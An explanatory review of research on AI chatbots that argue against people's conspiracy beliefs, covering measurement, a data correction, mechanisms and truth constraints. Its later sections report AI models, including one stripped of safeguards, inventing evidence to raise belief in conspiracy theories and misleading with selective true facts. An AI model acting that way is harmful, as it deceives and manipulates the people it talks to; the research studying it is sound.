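# Which beliefs change when an AI system presents counterevidence, and what makes a belief resist

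## How a belief change in an AI conversation is measured

Since 2024, psychologists have run experiments in which a person states a belief, gives reasons for it, and then discusses it with an AI system that argues against it. Researchers measure the change by comparing the person's ratings of the belief before and after the conversation. Most of this work concerns conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. Many psychologists thought such beliefs were nearly immune to evidence because they satisfy needs for control, certainty or uniqueness. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) offers a simpler explanation, that earlier corrections may have failed because they were generic, while each believer has particular evidence in mind.

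Costello and colleagues quote one participant who had discussed the Illuminati, a secret society that supposedly steers world affairs, with an AI. The participant wrote that the AI gave "a response that made real, logical, sense". This remark suggests that the conversation had some effect, but it doesn't show how much the belief changed or whether it would have changed anyway.

A belief is a view about what is true, such as the view that the Illuminati exist. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation, such as support for a policy or dislike of a government. Someone may dislike a government partly because they think the Illuminati run it, and can still dislike it after they stop believing that. Counterevidence means facts or arguments that, if accepted, make a belief less likely to be true. A debunking dialogue is a conversation in which an AI system answers a person's stated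 reasons with counterevidence, and the target belief is the belief that the conversation is meant to change.

A belief resists if it changes less than other beliefs do, measured against a control group and given comparable counterevidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran debunking dialogues in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell about 7 points more than in the control groups on a 100-point scale, roughly half the fall that the 2024 article reported for mostly older theories. But the AI had less evidence to present because the public still knew little about either attacker, so the smaller change doesn't by itself show that these beliefs were more resistant.

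### The standard procedure

The 2024 article set out a procedure that the same group reused with small changes in later experiments. It begins with an open question, so participants don't have to pick a belief from a list. In one version, they read that some theories attribute significant events to secret plans, then say whether they find any such theory credible or compelling, which one, and why. On the next page, they describe the evidence, events, sources or personal experiences that influenced them.

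A language model condenses these answers into a single sentence. For a believer in the Illuminati, it might read: "A secret society called the Illuminati controls the world's governments." The participant says whether the summary is accurate and uses a slider to rate their confidence that it is true, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). They also rate how important the theory is to their understanding of the world, from 0 to 8. The researchers exclude anyone who named no conspiracy theory or rated the sentence below 50, because they don't hold the belief that the conversation is supposed to reduce.

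The researchers then randomly assign each person to a debunking dialogue or a control conversation. For the debunking dialogue, the model receives the person's theory, reasons and rating, and is instructed to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. It first responds to their reasons, and three rounds of exchange follow. In the 2024 experiments, this took 8.4 minutes on average. The AI does most of the writing. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined conversations from a public website where the researchers offer the same kind of dialogue, and found that most of the AI's messages were over 400 words, while most of the visitors' messages were under 50.

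In the control conversation, the person talks with the same AI for a similar length of time about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Afterwards, everyone rates the original summary sentence a second time.

### The 2024 experiments

The Science article reports two experiments with American adults recruited through CloudResearch Connect, a service that finds people for paid surveys. One ran in January 2024 and the other in two waves in February and March. The conversations were with GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model. The authors corrected their data in September 2026, which changed the published sample counts. The corrected counts after screening are 748 people in the January experiment and 1,346 in the February–March experiment. The primary analyses include the 2,044 people who gave both ratings.

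The January participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, on subjects such as the moon landing and the death of Princess Diana, and then described one of their own. Costello and colleagues worried that the list might have suggested theories to participants, so they left it out of the February–March experiment. They also softened the wording of the opening question and disabled pasting, so that participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers.

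In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more after a debunking dialogue than after a control conversation in January (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and by 12.3 points more in February–March (10.1 to 14.7). The difference was 11.0 points in a supplementary sample from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive. The fall did not differ reliably between kinds of conspiracy theory. It was 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 for theories about COVID-19, although political beliefs like these might have been expected to resist change.

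Only the January participants got follow-up surveys, about 10 days and 2 months after the conversation. Of the original sample, 631 people answered the first survey and 529 answered the second. Both times, average belief was within one point of its level just after the conversation. People whose old belief came back might have been more likely to drop out, so the researchers also calculated the effect as if all missing participants had returned to their starting ratings. The difference from the control group was still 12.7 points.

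The January experiment also tested whether the change spread to other theories by having participants rate the 15 well-known theories again after the conversation. Average belief in these theories, excluding any that matched the one a participant had discussed, fell by 3.05 points after a debunking dialogue and rose by 1.64 points after a control conversation. Two months later, the debunking group was still 2.46 points below its starting level. These changes are small, but the average includes many theories that a given participant never believed and so could hardly believe less. Among theories that participants had rated above 50, belief fell by 9.39 points after a debunking dialogue and by 3.32 points after a control conversation.

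A professional fact-checker hired for the study examined 128 claims the model made in a representative set of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The change in belief therefore probably did not depend on invented evidence, at least in the kinds of conversation the fact-checker read.

### The correction

In June 2026, Science attached an editorial expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal is still looking into it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had learned that outsiders could not easily reproduce some of the published values from the public data. They investigated and found that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Separately,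 the accepted manuscript gives two different sample totals, 2,190 in the abstract and 2,327 (774 plus 1,553) in the methods section.

Costello and his coauthors sent *Science* the raw data, a corrected analysis and new results, and reported that the new results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello told Retraction Watch that no finding or conclusion would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

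A corrected version of the data went online on 29 September 2026 in the article's public archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Data from*. Its summary keeps the main claims: a reduction of about 20%, still present after two months, and some change in unrelated conspiracy beliefs. The article had described robust standard errors, which allow for unequal scatter in the data, but the original code used ordinary ones, and the correction keeps them. This choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimates. The detailed list of corrections is in a companion package on the repository Zenodo, so the figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points, like the follow-up and spillover figures, are still those of the original analysis. The tables in the archive are described as final, and replacement supplementary materials are mentioned, but no decision by Science is recorded there. In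 early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the journal had formally corrected the article.

The errors concern who belongs in the sample, and wrongly including or excluding a few hundred people could create an effect this large only if the errors were very selective. Replications by other researchers are more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, though its article gives no effect sizes.

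Most of the other replications share authors with the original. They include the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings and *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026). That study tested 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud, and tailored AI dialogues reduced their confidence in those claims more than a control dialogue did. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, extends the result to participants who thought they were talking to a human.

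### Why a control conversation is needed

A rating on a 0–100 scale is partly noise. Someone who answers 80 today might have answered 74 yesterday, depending on their mood, how they read the sentence, or where they happened to stop the slider. If researchers keep only the people who gave high ratings, they will include some whose usual rating is lower, and those people will tend to give a lower rating the second time. This drop, called regression to the mean, can be mistaken for persuasion even when no one has been persuaded.

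The size of the drift depends on how consistent the ratings are. If m is the average rating in the whole population, r is the correlation between two ratings by the same people, and the ratings are equally spread out both times, then a person who first answers x will on average next answer

m + r(x − m).

If answers average 60 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.9, people who start at 90 will answer 87 on average the second time. That is a drop of three points even though nobody has argued with them. With a correlation of 0.7, they would drop nine points.

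Debunking experiments are prone to regression to the mean because they admit only people who rate their belief at 50 or more. Someone whose answers vary around 50 gets in on a high day and stays out on a low one, so those who get in tend to give lower ratings the next time even if their belief hasn't changed. The 2024 data seem to show this clearly. People in the control group, who chatted about firefighters or pets, rated their belief 1.64 points higher the second time across all the theories they had not discussed. Counting only the theories they had first rated above 50 turned that rise into a fall of 3.32 points.

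A control conversation measures that drift, along with any other effect of answering the same question twice or spending several minutes with a chatbot. For beliefs that participants described themselves, ratings in the control group fell by only 1.0% in January and 2.9% in February–March, compared with 21.4% and 19.4% after debunking dialogues. Regression to the mean therefore explains little of the fall after debunking. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a set of experiments that mostly varied one feature of the dialogue at a time, included a control group of 203 people for the same purpose.

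The comparison usually takes the form of a regression:

later rating = a + b × treatment + c × earlier rating + error.

Treatment is 1 for a debunking dialogue and 0 for a control conversation, so b is the difference in later ratings between the two groups for people who started at the same rating. Some researchers use the change in rating as the outcome instead. As Costello, Rabb and colleagues point out, this gives the same b, because subtracting the earlier rating from both sides only changes that rating's coefficient from c to c − 1.

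Results without a control group need more caution. On the public website, Dollman found that 61% of visitors ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% ended more certain. Noise in the ratings would make some people appear more certain after any conversation, and without a comparison group it is impossible to know how many. The 17% is therefore not clear evidence of backfire, in which counterevidence strengthens a belief. Findings about who changes most need the same caution. Hopkins and colleagues report that the Republicans with the strongest belief in election fraud showed the largest decreases. Regression to the mean would also produce that pattern, so it is evidence of persuasion only to the extent that equally firm believers in the control dialogue showed smaller decreases.

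### One result in several units

Researchers and journalists report these changes in several units, so the same change can look very different. As an example, suppose there are ten people in two groups of five, and both groups have the same spread of starting ratings.

| | Debunking dialogue: before | After | Control conversation: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| | 90 | 80 | 90 | 88 |
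| | 80 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| | 70 | 45 | 70 | 68 |
| | 60 | 35 | 60 | 56 |
| **Average** | **80** | **64** | **80** | **78** |

Average belief in the debunking group fell by 16 points, or 20% of its starting value. (Averaging each person's percentage fall instead gives 22.7%, because a given number of points is a larger share of a low starting rating.) Average belief in the control group fell by 2 points. The difference between the groups, 14 points, is the only one of these figures that estimates the effect of the counterevidence. Two of the five people in the debunking group (40%) crossed the midpoint of the scale and now think the theory is more likely false than true, while nobody in the control group did.

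The share of people who cross the midpoint is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on where they start. Someone who drops from 80 to 60 still counts as a believer, while someone who drops from 52 to 48 counts as a convert despite moving much less.

In the January 2024 experiment, belief fell by an average of 21.4% in the debunking group, and the difference between the groups was 16.8 points. The 21.4% figure is an average over people who changed a lot, a little or not at all, so it does not mean that one believer in five gave up the theory. When the dialogue ended, 27.4% of the debunking group rated their theory below the midpoint of 50, against 2.4% of the control group, so nearly three quarters of the debunking group still rated it at 50 or higher.

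Academic papers also report Cohen's d, which is the difference from control divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. In the imaginary groups, the starting ratings have a standard deviation of 15.8, which gives a d of 0.89. Cohen's d helps compare studies that use different scales, but it can mislead when the scale is the same. The February–March experiment and the Lucid sample produced nearly equal differences, 12.3 and 11.0 points, but their values of d were 0.79 and 0.53. Dividing each difference by its d gives an implied standard deviation of about 16 points in the February–March experiment and about 21 in the Lucid sample, which explains the gap. Points relative to control are therefore safer for comparing how much different beliefs move.

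### Who takes part, and what a rating shows

The participants are mostly Americans who fill in online surveys for money, and many are screened out. In the larger experiment in *Just the Facts*, 3,988 people entered and 1,290 remained for analysis; the largest group excluded was the 1,828 people who did not describe a conspiracy theory. In the other experiment, Costello and colleagues turned away 483 of 2,082 people because they were using mobile devices. Everyone also had to pass attention checks and a test of writing quality. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the result describes people who are willing to type out their reasons and read long replies. Costello and colleagues noted in 2024 that they had not tested people active in conspiracy groups, and doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

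Visitors to the public website are unpaid, but they are no more representative than paid participants. Dollman found that 68% of the visitors who stated a party leaned Democratic, and that more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third of visitors withheld their data from research, and Dollman suspects that this group includes the most distrustful people.

Ratings can also be hard to interpret. The most common pattern on the website was to answer 100 both before and after the conversation, which 9% of visitors did. Another 3% answered 50 both times. They may have been uncertain, or they may never have moved the slider, which starts at 50.

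The summary sentence often includes evidence the participant cited, so a lower rating could mean that the person now doubts that evidence but still believes in the plot. Several checks suggest that this is not the main explanation. For 303 people in the January 2024 experiment whose theory closely resembled one of the 15 standard ones, belief could be measured with the standard wording instead, and it still fell by 12.0 points relative to control. After the Kirk assassination, ratings of the participants' own theories fell by 7.48 points relative to control, and ratings of a fixed statement that there was a cover-up or conspiracy fell by 7.46. In *Just the Facts*, the effect held up when Costello and colleagues kept the cited evidence out of the summary sentence, and also when they collected the first rating before people had elaborated on their evidence.

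People can lower their rating of a conspiracy theory without accepting the official account. In an experiment after the attempt on Trump's life, Costello, Rabb and colleagues found less belief in conspiracies but no reliable rise in trust in the official explanation, perhaps because no clear official explanation existed yet.

People may also lower a rating out of politeness, or to look reasonable after a long argument. A control conversation can't rule this out, because nobody in it has had an argument to concede. The follow-up at two months makes politeness a less likely explanation, since the conversation was long over, although people may remember their earlier answers. Behaviour would be a better test, but there is little evidence about it. In February–March 2024, people who had been through a debunking dialogue said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted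 their theory, but those are stated intentions. Costello and colleagues tried to measure something closer to an action. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asked whether the person would sign it. Many of the petitions didn't oppose the theory. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, the model wrote a petition for more government openness about aliens. The researchers had to discard the measure.

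## What in the conversation changes the belief

In a debunking dialogue, people receive counterevidence, but they also spend several minutes with a patient and fluent machine that the instructions describe as "neutral and non-judgmental". Any of this could lower their belief ratings. Researchers have considered four explanations, which lead to different predictions about who or what else could change the same beliefs.

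The evidence explanation is that believers have reasons, and they change their minds when someone answers those reasons with relevant facts and arguments. The AI has an advantage because a participant may name almost any theory, and even a well-informed human opponent knows only a small part of the evidence about all of them. The source explanation is that people defer to the AI because they think it is more objective than a person, a tendency that psychologists call the machine heuristic. The format explanation is that people change their minds because the conversation is private and polite, lets them raise objections, and may wear those objections down with long replies. Some researchers give a similar explanation for the lasting effects of deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long and respectful conversations with voters.

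The last possibility is that the fall in belief is an artefact of measurement. It could come from asking people to explain their theory just before they first rate it, or from people conceding a narrow point about the evidence in the sentence they rate.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. Study 1, with 1,290 believers and GPT-4, compared the standard dialogue with seven variants. If belief falls much less when a feature is removed, that feature matters.

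| Condition | What changes | People | Average fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the standard debunking dialogue | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI has to inform instead of persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | The AI keeps its replies as short as it can | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Overt | Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
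| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rate the belief before they elaborate on it | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No Facts | The AI has to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Only No Facts differs clearly from the baseline. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it in No Facts and 16.5% in the baseline. Even the 3.8-point fall in No Facts may overstate the AI's effect, because Study 1 had no control conversation. In Study 2, ratings fell by 1.4 points after a control conversation, so over a third of the 3.8 points could be drift.

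The other six variants are evidence against the rival explanations. People changed their minds when they knew that the AI wanted to persuade them, and when they expected an argument. They also did so in Just-the-Facts and Concise, where the AI dropped most of its friendliness, although the researchers had asked only for information in the first and brevity in the second. Both changes to the measurement left the fall in belief about as large as before.

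These features could still have an effect. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is 53% to 63% of the baseline fall. If announcing the AI's aim had reduced the effect by a third, the study would probably have missed it. Beliefs changed by an estimated 1.8 points less in the Overt condition than in the baseline, with an interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more.

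Costello and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For each of the six variants, the data were between 4 and 9 times as probable if the variant made no difference as if it made one. But that ratio depends on how large a difference the alternative hypothesis allows, and theirs allowed very large ones, with a standard deviation of 20 points when the whole baseline fall was only 11. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratios drop to between 2 and 5. A safer conclusion is that each variant probably kept at least half of the baseline effect, which the researchers calculated was at least 97% likely. They also tested each feature separately, so two of them may be able to replace each other, in which case removing both would reduce the effect more.

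The No Facts result has a different weakness because the condition removed several things at once. The instructions prohibited "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and other appeals to reason, although the AI still had to make its disagreement with the theory clear. It used stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling instead. One participant believed that 5G networks had caused COVID-19. The AI compared the idea to a new song that people suddenly notice everywhere, and the participant's rating fell from 75 to 20. Another believed that the government and drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer. The AI wrote about hard-working doctors and nurses, and that participant's rating stayed at 100.

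So the comparison can't show whether the loss came from the missing facts, the missing reasoning or the added stories. A lower word count probably doesn't explain it, because the AI averaged 829 words in No Facts conversations and only 588 in Concise ones. The AI also didn't follow its instructions perfectly. It asked one believer in an ancient secret society to imagine keeping world-changing secrets for centuries, which is an argument even without facts. That person's rating fell from 75 to 50.

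### A conversation or a single message

Study 2 tested the conversational format with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue and by 11.8 points after a single AI message tailored to the person's reasons. Relative to the control conversation, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

The dialogue probably changed beliefs more than the single message did. Costello and colleagues calculated a 97% probability that it worked better and a 71% probability that the advantage was more than 2 points. Dropouts may explain part of the gap, since 5.1% of people left during the dialogue, compared with 0.8% in the single-message group. When the researchers counted everyone who left as having no change in belief, the gap shrank from 2.9 points to 2.2.

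Experiments on politics had similar results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI conversations about British political issues with 200-word messages by the same models. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The messages alone therefore had 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect, not far below the 79% in Study 2.

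A single message that answers someone's own reasons is still tailored to that person, unlike a leaflet. Neither study in *Just the Facts* included a generic message, so they can't show how much of the effect depends on the tailoring.

### What the AI wrote

Another way to test the evidence explanation is to examine what the AI wrote. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each Study 1 conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, such as presenting conflicting evidence, citing credible sources, building rapport and telling stories. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into five groups.

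Belief fell more when the AI offered more facts and reasoned rebuttal, and when it cited more sources and experts. In an analysis of 658 conversations from four of the conditions, each additional standard deviation of factual rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point drop in belief, and each additional standard deviation of sources with a further 3.2-point drop. The estimates for rapport, stories and metaphors, and appeals to empathy or harm were slightly below zero and could easily be due to chance. Most of the explanations participants gave for changing their minds also concerned facts and logic.

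These associations are correlational, because nobody randomized how much evidence each person got within a condition. When a theory is easier to refute, the AI can write a better rebuttal, but the believer may also have less reason to hold on to the theory. Someone who gives specific reasons makes a specific answer possible, but may also be more willing to listen to one. The associations may also overstate the effect of evidence. The statistical model predicted that the changes in strategy under No Facts would reduce belief change by 16 points, but the actual reduction in that analysis was 8.

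Beliefs did not change noticeably more in conversations that contained more facts. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted every factual claim from the AI's messages, and Gemini 3 Flash sorted them into types. A baseline dialogue in Study 1 contained about 26 claims, of which 12 or 13 were specific and checkable, while a No Facts conversation contained fewer than one checkable claim on average. But across 1,963 conversations from both studies, each additional specific claim was associated with essentially no additional change in belief (−0.003 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09).

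This need not contradict the finding that factual rebuttal is associated with belief change, because the two analyses measure different things. The strategy rating reflects how directly the AI answers the person's reasons by giving contrary evidence, offering other explanations and pointing out flaws in the argument. The count includes any specific statement that someone could check, whether or not it answers those reasons. In baseline dialogues, first messages with more checkable claims tended to get lower ratings for factual rebuttal (correlation of −0.30).

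Probability theory gives a reason to expect this. If someone updates a belief in line with the evidence, then

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the new fact is if the belief is true, divided by how probable it is if the belief is false. A person who is 80% confident has odds of 4 to 1. A fact that is four times as probable if the belief is false brings them down to even odds, or 50%. A fact that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, and twenty such facts change nothing either. Several facts from the same report may add little to the first one, because a person who doubts the report will doubt them all.

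How much a fact matters to someone also depends on their reasons for the belief. One of the claims in Study 1 was that the American flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge. That matters a lot to someone who thinks the landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave, but very little to someone who doubts it because of the shadows in the photographs.

The experimental results fit this account. The Concise dialogues had about a third fewer claims than the baseline with no detectable loss of effect, and the single message in Study 2 had most of the dialogue's effect with 19 claims instead of 44. The type of claim may matter more than the number. Belief fell by about 1.5 points more for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of claims that were logical arguments, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep the moon hoax secret for over 50 years.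 It fell by 2 points less for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share that were moral or political statements. These findings are also correlational, and the researchers developed the categories from the data after the experiments.

### Who seems to be speaking

Everyone in *Just the Facts* knew they were dealing with an AI, so those experiments can't rule out that the evidence was persuasive only because an AI presented it. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Esther Boissin, a psychologist at Cornell University, and her coauthors had participants discuss a belief they held with GPT-4o for two rounds. The researchers randomly described the model as an AI tool or as a human expert, and separately varied whether it wrote in a more human, conversational tone. They found no significant difference between any of these conditions.

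The human label was less convincing than the researchers intended. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that only 45% of the people in the expert condition described the speaker as human when asked afterwards, and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. Comparing the groups would therefore understate any effect of believing the label. If the label made a difference of 4 points to the people who believed it, and none to the rest, the groups would differ by less than 2 points. Belief fell by a similar amount among people who thought they were talking to a person, but they are not a random group, since the people who noticed the deception may differ from them in many ways.

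Participants could name a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts would reject, such as an unconventional theory about disease. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points, and belief in the other claims fell by about 6. People chose which belief to discuss, so the gap doesn't prove that conspiracy theories are easier to correct. The other beliefs may have started from different ratings or given the AI less material for a counterargument.

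Not every study finds that the label is irrelevant. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce such beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". On that view, people discount arguments they think come from an AI, and the same arguments would work better if people thought they came from a human. This counts against the usual source explanation, which is that people defer to the machine, but it also means that the source can matter.

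Suspicion of bias also seems to matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment on misconceptions that led some participants to see the model as politically biased. Those participants found it less persuasive (by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger version of the treatment) and were less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again.

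The results are compatible if people mostly judge the arguments but discount them when they have a reason to distrust the speaker. "AI" and "expert" are both fairly respectable, so swapping the labels may change little. An AI that openly tries to persuade, as in the Overt condition, also arouses less suspicion than one that seems to be on the other political side. Boissin made a similar point when she told Dolan that the source might still matter in other settings. She said her group planned to test an AI that people see as hostile or untrustworthy.

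### Facts and accuracy in political conversations

The evidence explanation was developed for conspiracy theories, but it is also supported by experiments on politics, which usually measure attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and measured how far people moved towards the policy position the AI defended. They randomly assigned the AI one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling it to present facts and evidence worked best, shifting people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values) did worse than the basic instruction.

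Unlike *Just the Facts*, this study found a strong positive relation between the number of checkable claims a strategy made the AI produce and how persuasive the strategy was. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more change, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect between all the experimental conditions. The two findings may not conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues compared whole strategies, which change the kind of argument as well as the number of claims, while *Just the Facts* compared individual conversations. The political conversations contained only 5.6 claims on average, compared with 26 in the baseline dialogues, although the counting methods differed. Going from 5 claims to 10 may well help more than going from 25 to 30.

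Personalization had a small effect in the political experiments. Giving the model information about the person, which in one version included their starting attitude and their explanation of it, added 0.43 points on average. Even without this information, the AI could respond to whatever people wrote during the conversation, so the experiments didn't test generic against tailored arguments. The result suggests that information about a person adds little to a model's persuasiveness beyond what they bring up themselves.

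In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than typical video advertisements do. The models mostly used relevant facts and evidence, not sophisticated psychological techniques. *Just the Facts* cites this work's finding that the AI became much less persuasive in Canada and Poland when the researchers didn't let it use facts.

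Jillian Fisher, who studies AI and society at the University of Washington, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it is an open question why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not humans. Costello and colleagues suspect that humans would do about as well if they could produce comparable evidence on the spot. None of these experiments tested this by giving human debunkers the AI's evidence.

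The models often got facts wrong. Overall, 81% of their claims in the British experiments were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. Telling a model to concentrate on facts was the most effective strategy, but it reduced accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others. Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, two commentators quoted in Nature Asia (2025), note that this happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

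Accuracy fell as persuasion rose, but this doesn't mean that false claims persuade better. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of false claims by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

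### Whether the evidence has to be true

If evidence changes beliefs, true beliefs may have an advantage, because more and better evidence supports them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The AI then argued either for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence.

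The researchers wanted participants whose beliefs could move either way, unlike the firm believers in the debunking experiments, so that they could compare the two directions fairly. They left out a control conversation because earlier ones had produced almost no change. This matters less here than in an ordinary debunking experiment, because drift in one direction can't explain why ratings rose in one group and fell in the other.

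The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two changes could easily be chance. The second experiment, with 814 people, used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made no noticeable difference. When instructed to promote the theory, the model tried to do so in 97% of conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points in that group and fell by 12.9 points in the other.

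One participant in the second experiment suspected that the government was spreading chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour, and initially rated this belief at 49. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for the theory, the rating rose to 99.

The direction of the arguments did affect how many people changed their ratings by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Truth may have an advantage in getting people to abandon a belief completely. But the average starting rating was 55, so ratings also had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

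In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments of the AI that promoted conspiracies as stronger and more informative than those of the debunking AI, and found it more collaborative. This is understandable, since it was agreeing with a theory they already found half credible. However, a pooled analysis of all four experiments in the same manuscript points in the opposite direction. The manuscript does not explain the discrepancy, so it is uncertain how general this preference is.

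The evidence explanation should therefore say that people respond to what looks like relevant evidence, which they have little opportunity to check during a conversation. The 2024 debunking dialogues contained almost no false claims because of the model and its task, not because participants kept them accurate.

#### Correcting the false belief afterwards

Everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI had probably misled them. In a second conversation, GPT-4o refuted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. The participant whose belief in chemical trails had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

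The correction came immediately and combined a confession with detailed counterevidence. Someone an AI misleads outside an experiment would usually get neither. These results show that a new false belief can be reversed under very good conditions, but not how long it would last if nobody tried to correct it.

#### Limiting the AI to accurate claims

A truth constraint is an instruction or safeguard that limits an AI system to accurate claims. In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues again used the ordinary GPT-4o but no longer allowed it to invent evidence. In both groups, they told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". They did not preregister this experiment separately, but they reused the design and analysis of the previous one.

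When the AI argued against the theory, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as before. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by only 4.6 points. An automated fact-check found that 5.9% of the claims in favour of the theories were false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment, which showed that the instruction had worked.

Two things reduced the effect. In about 15% of the conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the AI did argue for the theory, but belief rose by only 64% as much as before, or 7 or 8 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction mostly to the refusals, but by these figures the weaker arguments account for nearly half of it.

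An AI without permission to lie still raised belief by 7 or 8 points, which is considerable. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and omitting context, which researchers call paltering. In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly the average. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would find little to object to in many of these conversations, even though the conclusion was false.

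#### The model that refused

The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models at the time, with their normal safeguards. Each of the 1,272 participants talked to one model. The models again had permission to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the models themselves.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when instructed to | False claims in these conversations | Average change in belief |
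|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

When instructed to promote the conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. This shows that a capable model can behave this way without a special instruction, but the results for the other three models show that ordinary safeguards don't guarantee it. The table also doesn't support the idea that lies are especially persuasive. The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

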